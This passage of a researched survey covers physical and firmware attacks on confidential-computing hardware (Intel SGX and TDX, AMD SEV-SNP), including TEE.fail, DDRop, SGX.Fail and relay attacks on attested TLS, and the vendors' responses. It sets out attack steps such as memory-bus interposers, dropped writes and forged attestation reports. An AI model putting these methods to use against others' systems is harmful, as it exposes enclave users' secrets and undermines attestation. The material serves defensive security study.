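DDR5 memory is faster than DDR4, which makes its traffic harder to record, but on 28 October 2025 the same researchers showed that it can still be recorded. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that a hobbyist can make with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, again for less than $1,000. The researchers connected it to outdated logic analyzers not designed for this purpose. The analyzers could not keep up with DDR5 at full speed, so the researchers slowed the memory down, which the host can do.

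The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the device can inspect all the memory traffic in a server. In fact it could watch only one channel, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, before it allows SGX or TDX to run. The researchers worked around this in stages:

1. They worked out how the processor distributes physical addresses among the modules.
2. They modified the operating system to place the interesting parts of the enclave on the module they were watching.
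3. They flushed the caches, so that the enclave's data had to travel over the bus.
4. They paused and resumed the enclave at chosen points, so that the analyzer recorded the right moment.

The researchers targeted the Intel enclave that holds the Provisioning Certification Key. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave for attestation. The researchers observed it computing a single signature and recovered the key by matching ciphertexts against a table. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's verification service gave it the highest status, "UpToDate".

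With that key, the researchers certified attestation keys they had generated themselves, and could then forge SGX and TDX reports on any computer. According to the forum review, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a TDX report they forged with nonsensical launch measurements still passed as "UpToDate".

Intel lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers also attacked an AMD Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding switched on, a feature that does not keep ciphertext off the memory bus. They extracted a signing key from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a confidential virtual machine. The key belonged to the virtual machine and was not AMD's attestation key.

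An attacker who wants one particular secret does not need to attack attestation. Secret Network's contracts depend on a master key that all its validating servers share. Chuang and colleagues read one server's private key directly from the enclave's memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key, which would expose the data of every contract on the network. Issuing new attestation keys would not have prevented this. At the time, the network's currency was worth about $57 million.

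### Nvidia GPUs and BuilderNet

Nvidia's data center GPUs have their own protected mode, called Confidential Computing, and can sign attestation reports. A customer who rents such a GPU typically receives one report from the processor, about the confidential virtual machine, and another from the GPU. Both reports can be genuine even if the virtual machine is using a different GPU. The software in the virtual machine links the two by requesting the report from the GPU it is using, and the customer trusts that software because of the processor's report.

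Once attackers can forge the processor's report, they can run the customer's software outside any enclave. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine GPU report from another computer and presented it as their own. They attacked two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged programs in TDX virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected. SecurityWeek also identifies the stolen attestation keys as the source of the danger to Nvidia's system. The researchers did not need to break the GPU, and Nvidia could not have stopped them by fixing the GPU alone.

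The same forged reports would defeat a meter that counts GPU work inside a confidential virtual machine. The customer would see reports of a protected GPU and approved metering software, but the GPU might be in another building and the software might be a different version.

Block builders on the Ethereum blockchain choose which pending transactions go into the next block, and in what order. A builder who sees a large purchase coming can frontrun it by buying first and selling at the higher price. BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that handles millions of dollars a month, runs its builders in TDX so that the operators can't see or reorder other people's transactions for profit. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator with forged attestation could extract the service's configuration secrets and frontrun its users undetected. They used a non-production instance, so no user lost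 money, but the production service relied on the same attestation.

### DDRop: making writes disappear

WireTap and TEE.fail could only read memory. The address trick in BadRAM and Battering RAM was impractical on a DDR5 interposer because DDR5 changed how the processor sends commands to memory. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google found another way to alter memory on DDR5 servers. Their attack, DDRop, carries out the second toy example.

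DDR5 modules check each command for transmission errors using a parity bit, an extra bit that shows whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the check fails, the module ignores the command and raises an alert, and the processor can send the command again. DDRop's interposer corrupts a write command and blocks the alert, so the module ignores the write and the processor carries on as if the data had arrived.

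The interposer is a small board of switches that runs at DDR5's full speed, so the attacker doesn't have to slow the memory down. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts that cost $159 in total, including a $40 microcontroller. Installing the board takes minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely in software and needs control of the BIOS and either the operating system or the hypervisor. The paper says the board could be installed by data center staff, suppliers who tamper with modules in transit, or governments that compel access. The researchers have published the board designs and firmware, so an imitator can skip much of the development work.

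On Intel TDX, the attack begins with the attacker's own virtual machine. TDX keeps each virtual machine's private memory map in main memory, encrypted under that machine's key.

1. The attacker prepares a page of memory whose old contents will decrypt to map entries of the attacker's choice.
2. The host asks the TDX module to use this page for the attacker's memory map. The module first fills the page with empty entries.
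3. The interposer drops those writes, so the old contents stay in place.
4. The processor reads the page and follows the attacker's entries, which can point the virtual machine at any physical address in the server.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that the researchers used it to read a victim's private memory.

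They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode by corrupting its encrypted settings, as with RMPocalypse, and copied its memory.

In the last attack, the researchers gave their own virtual machine a false identity. Its settings are encrypted under its own key, so they could write any values they chose, and they replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the virtual machine requested an attestation report, the TDX module signed one with the false measurement.

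### Which results survive TDX's stronger mode

TDX has two integrity modes. The default, logical integrity, relies on the ownership bit stored with each block. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the 28-bit authentication code, which depends on the key.

| DDRop result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a victim's private memory | Shown | Not shown |
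| Switching a victim into debug mode | Shown | Not shown |
| Forging the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Shown | Shown |

In the stronger mode, a block that the attacker writes under one key fails the check when the processor reads it under the victim's key, which blocks the attacks on other people's virtual machines. The forged measurement still passes because the attacker's virtual machine and its settings share a key, and the dropped write still passes because the old block keeps its matching code.

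The stronger mode protects the memory of a virtual machine that is already running and holds secrets. But a host could still start a modified copy of the customer's software, give it the expected measurement, and receive the next secrets the customer sends. The mode helps even less when someone relies on a meter's readings, because the host can run an altered meter under a valid report instead of attacking the original.

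The effect on AMD is smaller. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with SEV-SNP virtual machines, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. Dropped writes also work against scalable SGX. On both vendors' servers, the attack uses functions the hypervisor needs to move protected pages. If the interposer drops the writes for such a move, the virtual machine finds old data at the new location, even if its software has no bugs.

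### From $170,000 to $159

Companies that relied on enclaves often played down physical attacks as laboratory work that needed expensive equipment. The usual figure was about $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues trace to Membuster, an attack that Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Membuster recorded the addresses that an enclave sent to memory. The processor encrypts data but not addresses, so the pattern of addresses can reveal what a program is doing. The attacker sees an access only if the data is not already in the processor's caches, so they have to force more traffic onto the bus without disturbing the enclave too much.

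| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What the attacker could do | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2019) | About $170,000 | Recorder on the memory bus | See which addresses an enclave uses | Classic SGX |
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | Brief access to a module, or software alone if the module is unlocked | Overwrite protected memory, forge attestation | SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | Interposer and control of the host | Read and write SGX memory, replay SEV-SNP memory | Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 |
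| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Interposer and control of the host | Extract an attestation key | Scalable SGX on DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Interposer and control of the host | Extract Intel's certification key and keys inside virtual machines | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Brief access to fit an interposer, control of the host | Drop writes, forge TDX measurements | TDX, scalable SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 |

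Membuster's and DDRop's prices are not directly comparable, because Membuster's equipment recorded traffic at high speed, while DDRop's board records nothing and only has to break chosen commands. TEE.fail is a fairer comparison with Membuster because it also records traffic, and its equipment cost less than a hundredth as much. DDRop's $159 is the price of one set of parts when ordering for ten, and excludes labor and development. Designing the board took considerable expertise, but later users can download the designers' work.

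Even $1,000 is little to a motivated attacker compared with the price of the server. Physical access is harder to get, but the machine's owner already has it.

### What Intel and AMD replied

AMD patched BadRAM but declined to patch the attacks that need an interposer. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* places Battering RAM outside the published threat model, and AMD said the same of TEE.fail. The distinction is defensible because software alone can sometimes carry out BadRAM, and a check at start-up can catch it. But a customer can still receive a forged attestation report from a patched machine.

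Intel did not assign a CVE number, the industry's identifier for security flaws, to WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel said it had stated the limits of its server memory encryption in a 2021 paper. It recommended cryptographic integrity as extra protection against attacks that create aliases, such as Battering RAM, and noted that fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors support it. DDRop has since shown that this mode does not stop a host from forging the launch measurement of its own virtual machine.

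Intel and AMD acknowledged DDRop but again ruled it out of scope because it needs physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The researchers see no simple software patch.

### Proposed fixes

The direct remedy would be to bring back encryption that changes with every write, together with freshness. This would require new hardware, because Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. It would also require a design that works for a terabyte of memory, which TEE.fail calls an open problem. The paper expects attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

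In the meantime, most proposals concern where the machine is and who looks after it. The simplest is an allow list, in which a verifier uses the chips' certificates to accept only chips it knows are in a secure place, so a key stolen from any other chip is useless. The WireTap paper likewise advised networks not to admit arbitrary servers and to require separate permission before trusting one.

The reliability of an allow list depends on the evidence behind it. Flashbots, a company that runs BuilderNet services, has designed a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance, in which the chip maker vouches for the processor and the data center operator vouches for its location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) sets out this approach for confidential virtual machines. Intel has announced a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a platform's owner confirm that a particular chip is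 theirs. By 2026 several blockchain projects were implementing location checks or allow lists.

These schemes keep out a stranger with a stolen key or a server in a garage, but they require trusting the data center operator again, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. When the server's owner runs it in their own building and is the one under scrutiny, the operator's endorsement is the owner vouching for themselves.

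## SGX.Fail and attested TLS: failures in deployed products (2022–2026)

Allow lists and TCB recovery protect only verifiers who use them. In *SGX.Fail* (2022), van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SGAxe, measured how quickly Intel's fixes reached users. They then broke two SGX systems in public use, the film player PowerDVD and the blockchain Secret Network.

### How a fix reaches a machine

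A microcode update is lost when the power goes off, so the computer has to load it again at every start. Under SGX, the operating system may be hostile and can't be trusted to do this, so Intel sends its SGX fixes to computer and motherboard makers, who build them into new BIOS versions. A faulty BIOS can ruin a motherboard, so each maker has to test the new version on each model. Owners then have to install it by hand, though they are usually advised not to update the BIOS unless necessary.

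The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six makers and searched the files for the microcode that fixed six serious SGX flaws. After a flaw became public, HP took 25 days to have a fix ready for half of its affected products, Lenovo took 125 days, and the median maker took 52 days. An earlier study of ordinary software found that 78.8% of security flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure.

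These figures probably make the manufacturers look better than they were. They show when an owner could have installed a fix, but the researchers could not see how many owners did. The researchers also assumed that every product that could get a fix had received one by the end of the survey. Some errors have the opposite effect, because manufacturers sometimes delete old updates from their websites. AMD's microcode is distributed the same way but takes longer. Across all updates, the median delay was 98 days for AMD and 61 for Intel.

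Intel's attestation service told SGX verifiers how up to date a machine was, and each verifier chose which answers to accept:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The machine meets Intel's current requirements |
| Configuration needed | A risky setting, such as the voltage control, is on |
| Software hardening needed | The enclave's own code must contain extra protections |
| Out of date | The machine lacks the fix for a known flaw |

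If a verifier rejects out-of-date machines, it turns away many honest users for weeks or months after each flaw is disclosed, but if it accepts them, their owners can use published attacks.

Even the strict choice has a gap, because of Intel's grace periods. Researchers reported the ÆPIC Leak flaw to Intel in December 2021 and published it, with attack code, on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to complete the TCB recovery by 7 March 2023, about seven months after publication. After the SGX.Fail team came forward, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops. Machines vulnerable to the published attack therefore still counted as trusted for at least 16 weeks.

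Intel can also revoke stolen keys one by one, but EPID, its anonymous signature scheme, handled this badly. A machine had to prove separately that its key was not any of the revoked ones, at about 5 milliseconds each. If an attacker stole and published 720,000 keys from one group, every attestation by an honest member would take

720,000 × 0.005 s = 3,600 s

or an hour. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues put the cost of such an attack at $36 million.

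### PowerDVD

When the study appeared, CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a computer. The discs are encrypted, and PowerDVD kept the keys in an SGX enclave so that the computer's owner could not copy them. The customer is therefore also the potential attacker, as is the owner of a machine with a compute meter.

CyberLink required SGX but accepted machines with the status "out of date". The researchers exploited this as follows:

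1. They ran Foreshadow on a laptop processor that lacked the 2018 fix, and extracted its attestation key.
2. They wrote a Python program that imitates Intel's quoting enclave. It ignores what is really running and signs any launch measurement they enter.
3. They took the enclave that downloads PowerDVD's keys out of SGX and ran it as an ordinary program.
4. The program sent CyberLink's server a forged attestation statement, and the server replied with the disc keys.
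5. They gave the keys to a modified version of a free video player and played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

CyberLink had also made a mistake unrelated to SGX. The copy-protection scheme's rules require its code to stay hidden, so PowerDVD's enclave was encrypted on disk. But the program came with a second file, probably left over from debugging, that contained nearly the same code unprotected.

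Refusing old machines would have fixed the first problem, but it would have cut off customers who had never updated their BIOS. Intel no longer puts SGX in chips for personal computers, so the PCs that support it are aging, and the researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting them. They suggested dividing customers into small groups with different keys, so that CyberLink could trace a pirated film to one group and revoke its key for future discs. An attacker could still break an enclave, but would gain less from it.

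### Secret Network and ÆPIC Leak

Secret Network was stricter: before its servers shared the master key with a new server, they checked its attestation statement for the right software and for known SGX flaws. The researchers passed these checks with a server that was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak but that Intel still classed as trusted.

ÆPIC Leak exploits the interrupt controller, the circuit that delivers signals from timers and devices to a processor core. Software can read the controller's settings as if they were a page of memory. On some Intel chips introduced in 2021, a read that starts between two settings returns old data from a buffer that carries data between the caches. The data arrives as the normal result of the read, so the attacker needs no cancelled instructions or cache timing. As with Foreshadow, the host can bring an enclave's data into the buffer by moving the enclave's pages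 out to ordinary memory and back.

The leak has gaps. It reveals only every second 64-byte line, and within a line it misses the first 4 bytes of every 16. The researchers wanted the AES key that sealed Secret Network's master key on disk, and they used the structure of AES to fill the gaps. AES expands its key into a series of round keys of four words each. Every word except the first is the previous word of the same round key combined, bit by bit, with the word in the same position of the round key before. With small numbers, the attacker might see this:

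| | Word 0 | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round key | hidden | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Next round key | hidden | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Word 1 of the second row is that row's word 0 XORed with 5, so the hidden word is 3 ⊕ 5 = 6. The other columns confirm that the rows belong together, since 3 ⊕ 9 = 10 and 10 ⊕ 12 = 6. With one complete round key, an attacker can run the expansion backwards to the original key. The researchers didn't know which of the ten rounds they had, so they tried them all. The sealed file's authentication code verified only with the right key.

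Getting the sealed file was easy because a server that only follows the blockchain needed a valid attestation but not the deposit of about $35,100 required of a server that proposes new blocks. The researchers registered a server with a Xeon E-2334 processor, and the network sent its enclave the master key. They also showed that ÆPIC Leak worked on the type of server hardware that the network's documentation required. Many users had thought the network safe because nobody had used the attack on that hardware before. The network also accepted other types of machines.

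The master key had stayed the same since the network introduced private contracts in 2020. Anyone who stole it could therefore have decrypted every private transaction ever made, revealing users' balances and payment histories. The researchers decrypted only their own transactions, signed a message to prove that they had held the key, and then deleted the key. A thief could not have used it to take users' money or rewrite the ledger, because Secret Network did not rely on SGX to prevent either. Only assets whose value lies in hidden data, such as a secret password, were at risk of theft.

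According to the SGX.Fail website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers alerted Secret Network's developers on 1 October 2022. Three days later the developers cancelled their own credentials with Intel's attestation service so that no new server could join. On 2 November they readmitted processor types without the flaw, identifying them by a group number in the attestation statement. After Intel's TCB recovery on 29 November, they could also admit patched machines of the affected types.

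These measures could not protect past transactions, because the encrypted records are public and the old master key still decrypts them. Someone who registered a vulnerable server before the freeze could extract the key from its disk years later without contacting the network again. The developers planned to introduce a new master key, which would protect only later transactions. TEE.fail exposed the network's master key again in 2025.

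### Attested TLS: the right software on the wrong machine

PowerDVD and Secret Network trusted machines with known flaws. Even if the machine a client checks is sound, the client's data may go to a different one.

A client usually connects to an enclave over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate that links its key to a name, such as a bank's web address. Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard replace the certificate with an attestation report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the client then never checks the server's name.

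Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an enclave in a cloud company's guarded data center. An attacker elsewhere has extracted the attestation key from a server they own and can reroute the hospital's network traffic.

1. The hospital opens a connection to the cloud company's address and sends a fresh random number.
2. The attacker redirects the connection to their own server.
3. The attacker creates a TLS key and writes a report with the launch measurement the hospital expects, the random number and a hash of the TLS key. They sign it with the stolen attestation key.
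4. The hospital checks the signature, the version numbers, the launch measurement, the random number and the TLS key, and all are as they should be.
5. The hospital sends the records, and the attacker reads them. The cloud company's server never took part.

This is a diversion attack, which an allow list of the cloud company's chips would stop. Without such a list, an attacker can use the attestation key of any machine in the world, as Sardar (2026) notes in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*. An ordinary certificate would also have stopped this attacker, who has none in the cloud company's name, but it would not stop the cloud company itself, which has one.

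A relay attack does not require the attestation key. The attacker first obtains the genuine enclave's TLS key, for example through a bug in its code. They then pass the hospital's random number to the enclave, receive a genuine report and present it as their own. The hospital has checked a healthy machine in the right building, but the attacker holds the keys to the connection.

Designers had tried to prevent this by putting other values into the report, such as the server's public key or a number computed early in the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven such methods with ProVerif, a program that searches models of protocols for attacks, and found that all seven fail. In these designs the server sends its report during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. The two sides have not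 yet derived the keys that will encrypt the data, so the report cannot depend on them.

The researchers propose sending the report after the handshake instead. Each side computes a number from the connection's secrets, and the enclave includes it in the report. In a relay there are two connections, one from the hospital to the attacker and one from the attacker to the enclave. If their numbers are 41 and 77, the genuine report contains 77, and the hospital, which expects 41, rejects it. A thief with a stolen attestation key could write 41 into a forged report, so the client also has to check an ordinary certificate. Sardar knew of no attack on this approach in April 2026, but a formal security proof was still in progress. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a way to bind reports to a connection without changing existing applications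 or certificates.

### Meta's Private Processing and other affected products

Sardar and his co-authors reported the diversion attacks to the internet standards body IETF in February 2025, and began telling vendors about relay attacks that October. The relay flaw in one product, Cocos AI, received the number CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 in March 2026. The findings reached a wider public in July, when the press reported them, among others SC Media, in *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). By September, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, the responses were as follows:

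| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' private data | Acknowledged the flaw in February 2026 and published advisories in March and August |
| Demonstration code of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | The group archived it in July |
| Privasys, enclave software | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a tool for running programs in confidential virtual machines | Published an advisory in July; the researchers still considered it vulnerable |
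| Meta's Private Processing | Changed its specification; the researchers still considered it vulnerable |

Private Processing has by far the largest potential audience of these products. It runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in confidential virtual machines on Meta's servers. The phone checks the launch measurement against a ledger kept by a third party, and Meta promises in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that not even Meta can read the request.

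The security company Trail of Bits found that the attestation reports of WhatsApp's Private Processing contained neither a time nor a random number from the phone. Someone who broke into an enclave once could therefore have saved its report and TLS keys and used them indefinitely (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The app now also enforces minimum patch levels. But in April 2026 Sardar, in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, listed Private Processing among the systems open to relay attacks, because it reused a random number from the TLS handshake. Meta's later specification adds a separate random number and the server's public key. That combination is also among the seven that failed. Meta revised its security guide again on 20 October 2026 but does not appear to have answered the researchers publicly.

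A relay attack on Private Processing would still require a TLS key from a genuine enclave, so the finding does not mean that outsiders can read WhatsApp messages at will. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells enclave software, but it is right about relay attacks. Diversion attacks are harder to separate from hardware flaws because they require a stolen attestation key, and Foreshadow, SGAxe and TEE.fail all extracted such keys. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues overstate the problem when they use the score of 7.5 to call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field. TEE.fail has no score in their comparison because the vendors declared it out of scope.

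### Signs of attacks outside research

Sardar's guidelines list TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM as practical uses of diversion, but researchers carried out all three. The closest thing to evidence of criminal use comes from Secret Network, whose developers estimated that 4% of the servers registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That figure includes honest operators who owned an affected processor. It leaves out anyone who got a sealed copy of the master key from an existing server without registering on the blockchain, which was also possible.

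According to SGX.Fail's website, there is no way to know whether anyone had tried the attack before. Between 9 August and 4 October 2022, an attacker needed only an inexpensive PC and the ordinary setup instructions to obtain a sealed copy of the key. Extracting the key from that copy took expertise, but the attacker could do it later.

The lack of confirmed real-world attacks is weak evidence of safety. Intel knows of no real use of Plundervolt, and the SGAxe researchers knew of no real use of CacheOut, but such attacks leave few traces, and nobody can see an attacker decrypting public records on their own computer. Secret Network argued in its technical description that real attackers mostly exploit mistakes in a system's design, not the enclave. That may well be true, since design mistakes are often easier to exploit, but ÆPIC Leak made the enclave easy to attack too.

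A state might be able to force a company to hand over a signing key instead of breaking in. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, describes a hypothetical case in which someone forces Meta to extract the signing key from one Private Processing server. Any computer could then present its own encryption key as one held inside an enclave, and WhatsApp would encrypt users' messages to it.

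## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves by year of publication. "Secrecy" means that the host could read enclave data, "correctness" that it could change data or results, and "attestation" that it could obtain a false statement about what was running.

| Year | Attack | Product | Access needed | What broke | Attestation key or report lost? | Fix |
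|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | SGX | Administrator | Secrecy, attestation | Key | Microcode, new keys |
| 2019 | Plundervolt | SGX | Administrator | Correctness, secrecy | Neither | BIOS, microcode, new keys |
| 2020 | SGAxe | SGX | Administrator | Secrecy, attestation | Key | Microcode, new keys |
| 2020 | VoltPillager | SGX | Physical | Correctness, secrecy | Neither | None |
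| 2021 | Voltage glitch on the secure processor | SEV, all versions to Zen 3 | Physical | Secrecy, attestation | Key | None for chips already sold |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | SGX | Administrator | Secrecy, attestation | Key | Microcode, new keys |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | SEV-ES, SEV-SNP | Administrator | Correctness, secrecy | Neither | Microcode for Zen 3 only |
| 2024 | BadRAM | SEV-SNP | Physical, sometimes software alone | Correctness, attestation | Report | Firmware |
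| 2025 | EntrySign | SEV-SNP | Administrator | Correctness | Neither | Microcode, firmware |
| 2025 | RMPocalypse | SEV-SNP | Administrator | All three | Report | Firmware |
| 2025 | Battering RAM | Scalable SGX, SEV-SNP | Physical | All three | Key (Intel), report (AMD) | None |
| 2025 | WireTap | Scalable SGX | Physical | Secrecy, attestation | Key | None |
| 2025 | TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical | Secrecy, attestation | Key (Intel only) | None |
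| 2026 | StackWarp | SEV-SNP | Administrator | Correctness, secrecy | Neither | Microcode |
| 2026 | Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Firmware | All three | Report | Firmware |
| 2026 | MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | SEV-SNP on Zen 3 | Firmware | Attestation | Key | None for chips already sold |
| 2026 | BreakFAST | SEV-SNP | Administrator | All three | Report | Firmware |
| 2026 | Staleus | SEV-SNP | Administrator | Secrecy, correctness | Host gained access after a genuine report | Firmware |
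| 2026 | DDRop | TDX, scalable SGX, SEV-SNP | Physical | All three on TDX | Report (TDX) | None |
| 2026 | Skyfall | SEV-SNP | Administrator | Secrecy | Neither | Microcode |
| 2026 | Mior | SEV-SNP | Firmware | All three | Report | Firmware |

In 14 of the 21 cases, the attacker needed only administrator rights or control of the firmware, and vendors fixed all of these except BadFuse on at least some of the affected chips. Of the seven attacks that need physical access, AMD fixed BadRAM and nobody has fixed the other six.

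Attestation also failed in 14 cases. In eight of them, the attacker could steal a signing secret and use it on any computer. ÆPIC Leak is one of these eight because its discoverers extracted the keys from Intel's quoting enclave, according to defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel’s SGX and Other TEEs* (2023). In the other six, the attacker could only obtain false reports from a machine under their control. These failures do less harm overall, but they are just as bad for someone checking a meter on its owner's server, because the owner needs false reports from only that machine.

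### The host controls the hardware

A common explanation for these failures is that an enclave shares hardware with its attacker. Wilke adds that the host's control of the machine removes much of the noise from ordinary side channels. Shared hardware accounts well for the leaks, since Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak and Skyfall all recovered enclave data from a cache or buffer that the host could also use.

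Shared hardware does not explain the attacks on AMD's secure processor, which runs neither the customer's programs nor the host's. Researchers broke into it with a voltage drop in 2021 and with old firmware in 2026. Sharing also does not explain EntrySign, a flaw that arose because AMD used the wrong cryptographic function to check microcode.

A narrower version of the explanation covers more of the table. In eight attacks, the host changed a setting on which the enclave's protection depended:

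- the processor's voltage (Plundervolt)
- the handling of an instruction that empties the caches (CacheWarp)
- the size recorded on a memory module (BadRAM)
- the switch for the stack engine (StackWarp)
- the routing or caching of the secure processor's memory requests (Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior)

Most of these settings exist for ordinary reasons, such as saving power or supporting different motherboards, and they were harmless while everyone trusted the administrator. Windows has the same problem. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes how researchers from Birmingham and Durham used false memory sizes to read enclaves that Windows protects from its own administrators. Sam Collins, the lead author, said that incorrect memory settings had originally been a reliability issue.

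BadAML, an attack from 2025, does not depend on a fault in the processor. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe its hardware and contain small programs for the operating system to run. A malicious host can supply a program that reads and writes the virtual machine's private memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP, and that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so customers there have nothing to compare them with.

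Sharing does not fully explain even the attacks on AMD's internal network. *BreakFAST* also faults the secure processor, which attaches its special privileges to every memory request, including those that don't need them. This is an ordinary design mistake in a component that everyone has to trust.

### Speed and memory size

Many of the attacks exploit features added to make processors faster. Foreshadow, SGAxe and Skyfall depend on instructions that run ahead of a check, and StackWarp depends on a circuit that reduces the number of additions the processor has to execute. The memory attacks from BadRAM to DDRop work because the vendors left out classic SGX's counters and hash tree so that enclaves could use more memory.

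*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption. That explains TEE.fail, but it only partly explains attacks that put old data back. If a processor mixed a new random number into every block and stored that number next to the block, the same data would never produce the same ciphertext twice, so an attacker could not build a dictionary. DDRop would still work, because the old block and its old random number would still decrypt to the old value.

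TDX's optional 28-bit authentication codes also do not stop replayed blocks, although they let a random change to a block through only about once in 268 million attempts.

Software can restore some of the lost protection. TEE.fail suggested pairing every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter, according to an article that a reader quotes under Schneier's post. Each 16-byte block then holds only 8 bytes of data, so the data takes up twice the space. The counter defeats the dictionary, but a host could still replay an old block unless the program knows which counter value to expect.

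Classic SGX shows the limits of stronger memory encryption. It had the counters and the integrity tree, but researchers still broke it with Foreshadow, Plundervolt, SGAxe and VoltPillager, because the leaks and errors arose inside the processor, before encryption. Performance doesn't explain the flaws behind EntrySign and MilanLaunchy. Both exploited a faulty check on a file that the machine loads once at start-up or during an update, when a slightly slower check would hardly matter.

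### Narrow patches and undocumented designs

Four of the attacks got around earlier fixes. SGAxe refilled a buffer that Intel's patch had emptied, VoltPillager changed the voltage after Intel had disabled the software control, and Battering RAM created its aliases after AMD's start-up check had finished. *SKYFALL* attributes its attack partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for the earlier timing flaws. In each case, the vendor had blocked a route to the weakness but had not removed the weakness itself, usually because that would have meant redesigning the chip.

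The attacks on AMD's start-up procedure look like another result of narrow patching, but each exploited a separate flaw, and AMD's patches seem to have fixed the flaws they targeted. Narrow patching also cannot explain the first attack of each kind, or BadFuse, where the host reinstalls old firmware.

Secrecy made some of these flaws harder to find. CacheOut, on which SGAxe relies, used a data path that Intel had never documented, and StackWarp used an undocumented setting. *Staleus* contains the first public analysis of one of the internal configuration networks in AMD's chips. Outside reviewers with access to the design might well have caught EntrySign earlier, because AMD had protected its microcode with an example key from a public standard.

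But secrecy did not create the flaws, and vendors have not prevented them by being more open. Intel described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, four years before WireTap and TEE.fail exploited them. AMD published the source code of its SEV firmware, which probably helped researchers find more flaws in AMD's start-up procedure than in Intel's. defuse.ca fairly points out that researchers found the CacheOut leak by experiment without knowing its cause, so Intel's secrecy hindered them but did not protect anyone.

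### One key for everything

A stolen attestation key explains how far the damage spreads, but not why the attacks succeed. Keysight (2025) describes WireTap as a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack, because one stolen key lets an attacker deceive every verifier that accepts any genuine chip. This description fits the eight cases in which attackers obtained a signing secret, but not CacheWarp or StackWarp, which corrupt a virtual machine while its genuine attestation report remains valid.

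*AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the arrangement as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. The forum reviewer suspects that both vendors keep the root keys of every chip they ship, which a government could then demand, but calls this speculation. Intel says that it does not know one of the secrets in its chips. Even if the suspicion is wrong, trust is still concentrated in the vendor. A customer who distrusts the cloud company can rent elsewhere or run the same program with two companies, but both may use processors from the same vendor.

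### What an enclave still does

A customer whose enclave is broken is often no worse off than one using an ordinary virtual machine. The Hacker News reports that Mior gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, whose users already trust the host. On a fully patched SEV-SNP server, an administrator needs an unpublished attack or physical access to copy a virtual machine's memory, which probably stops most intruders and curious employees.

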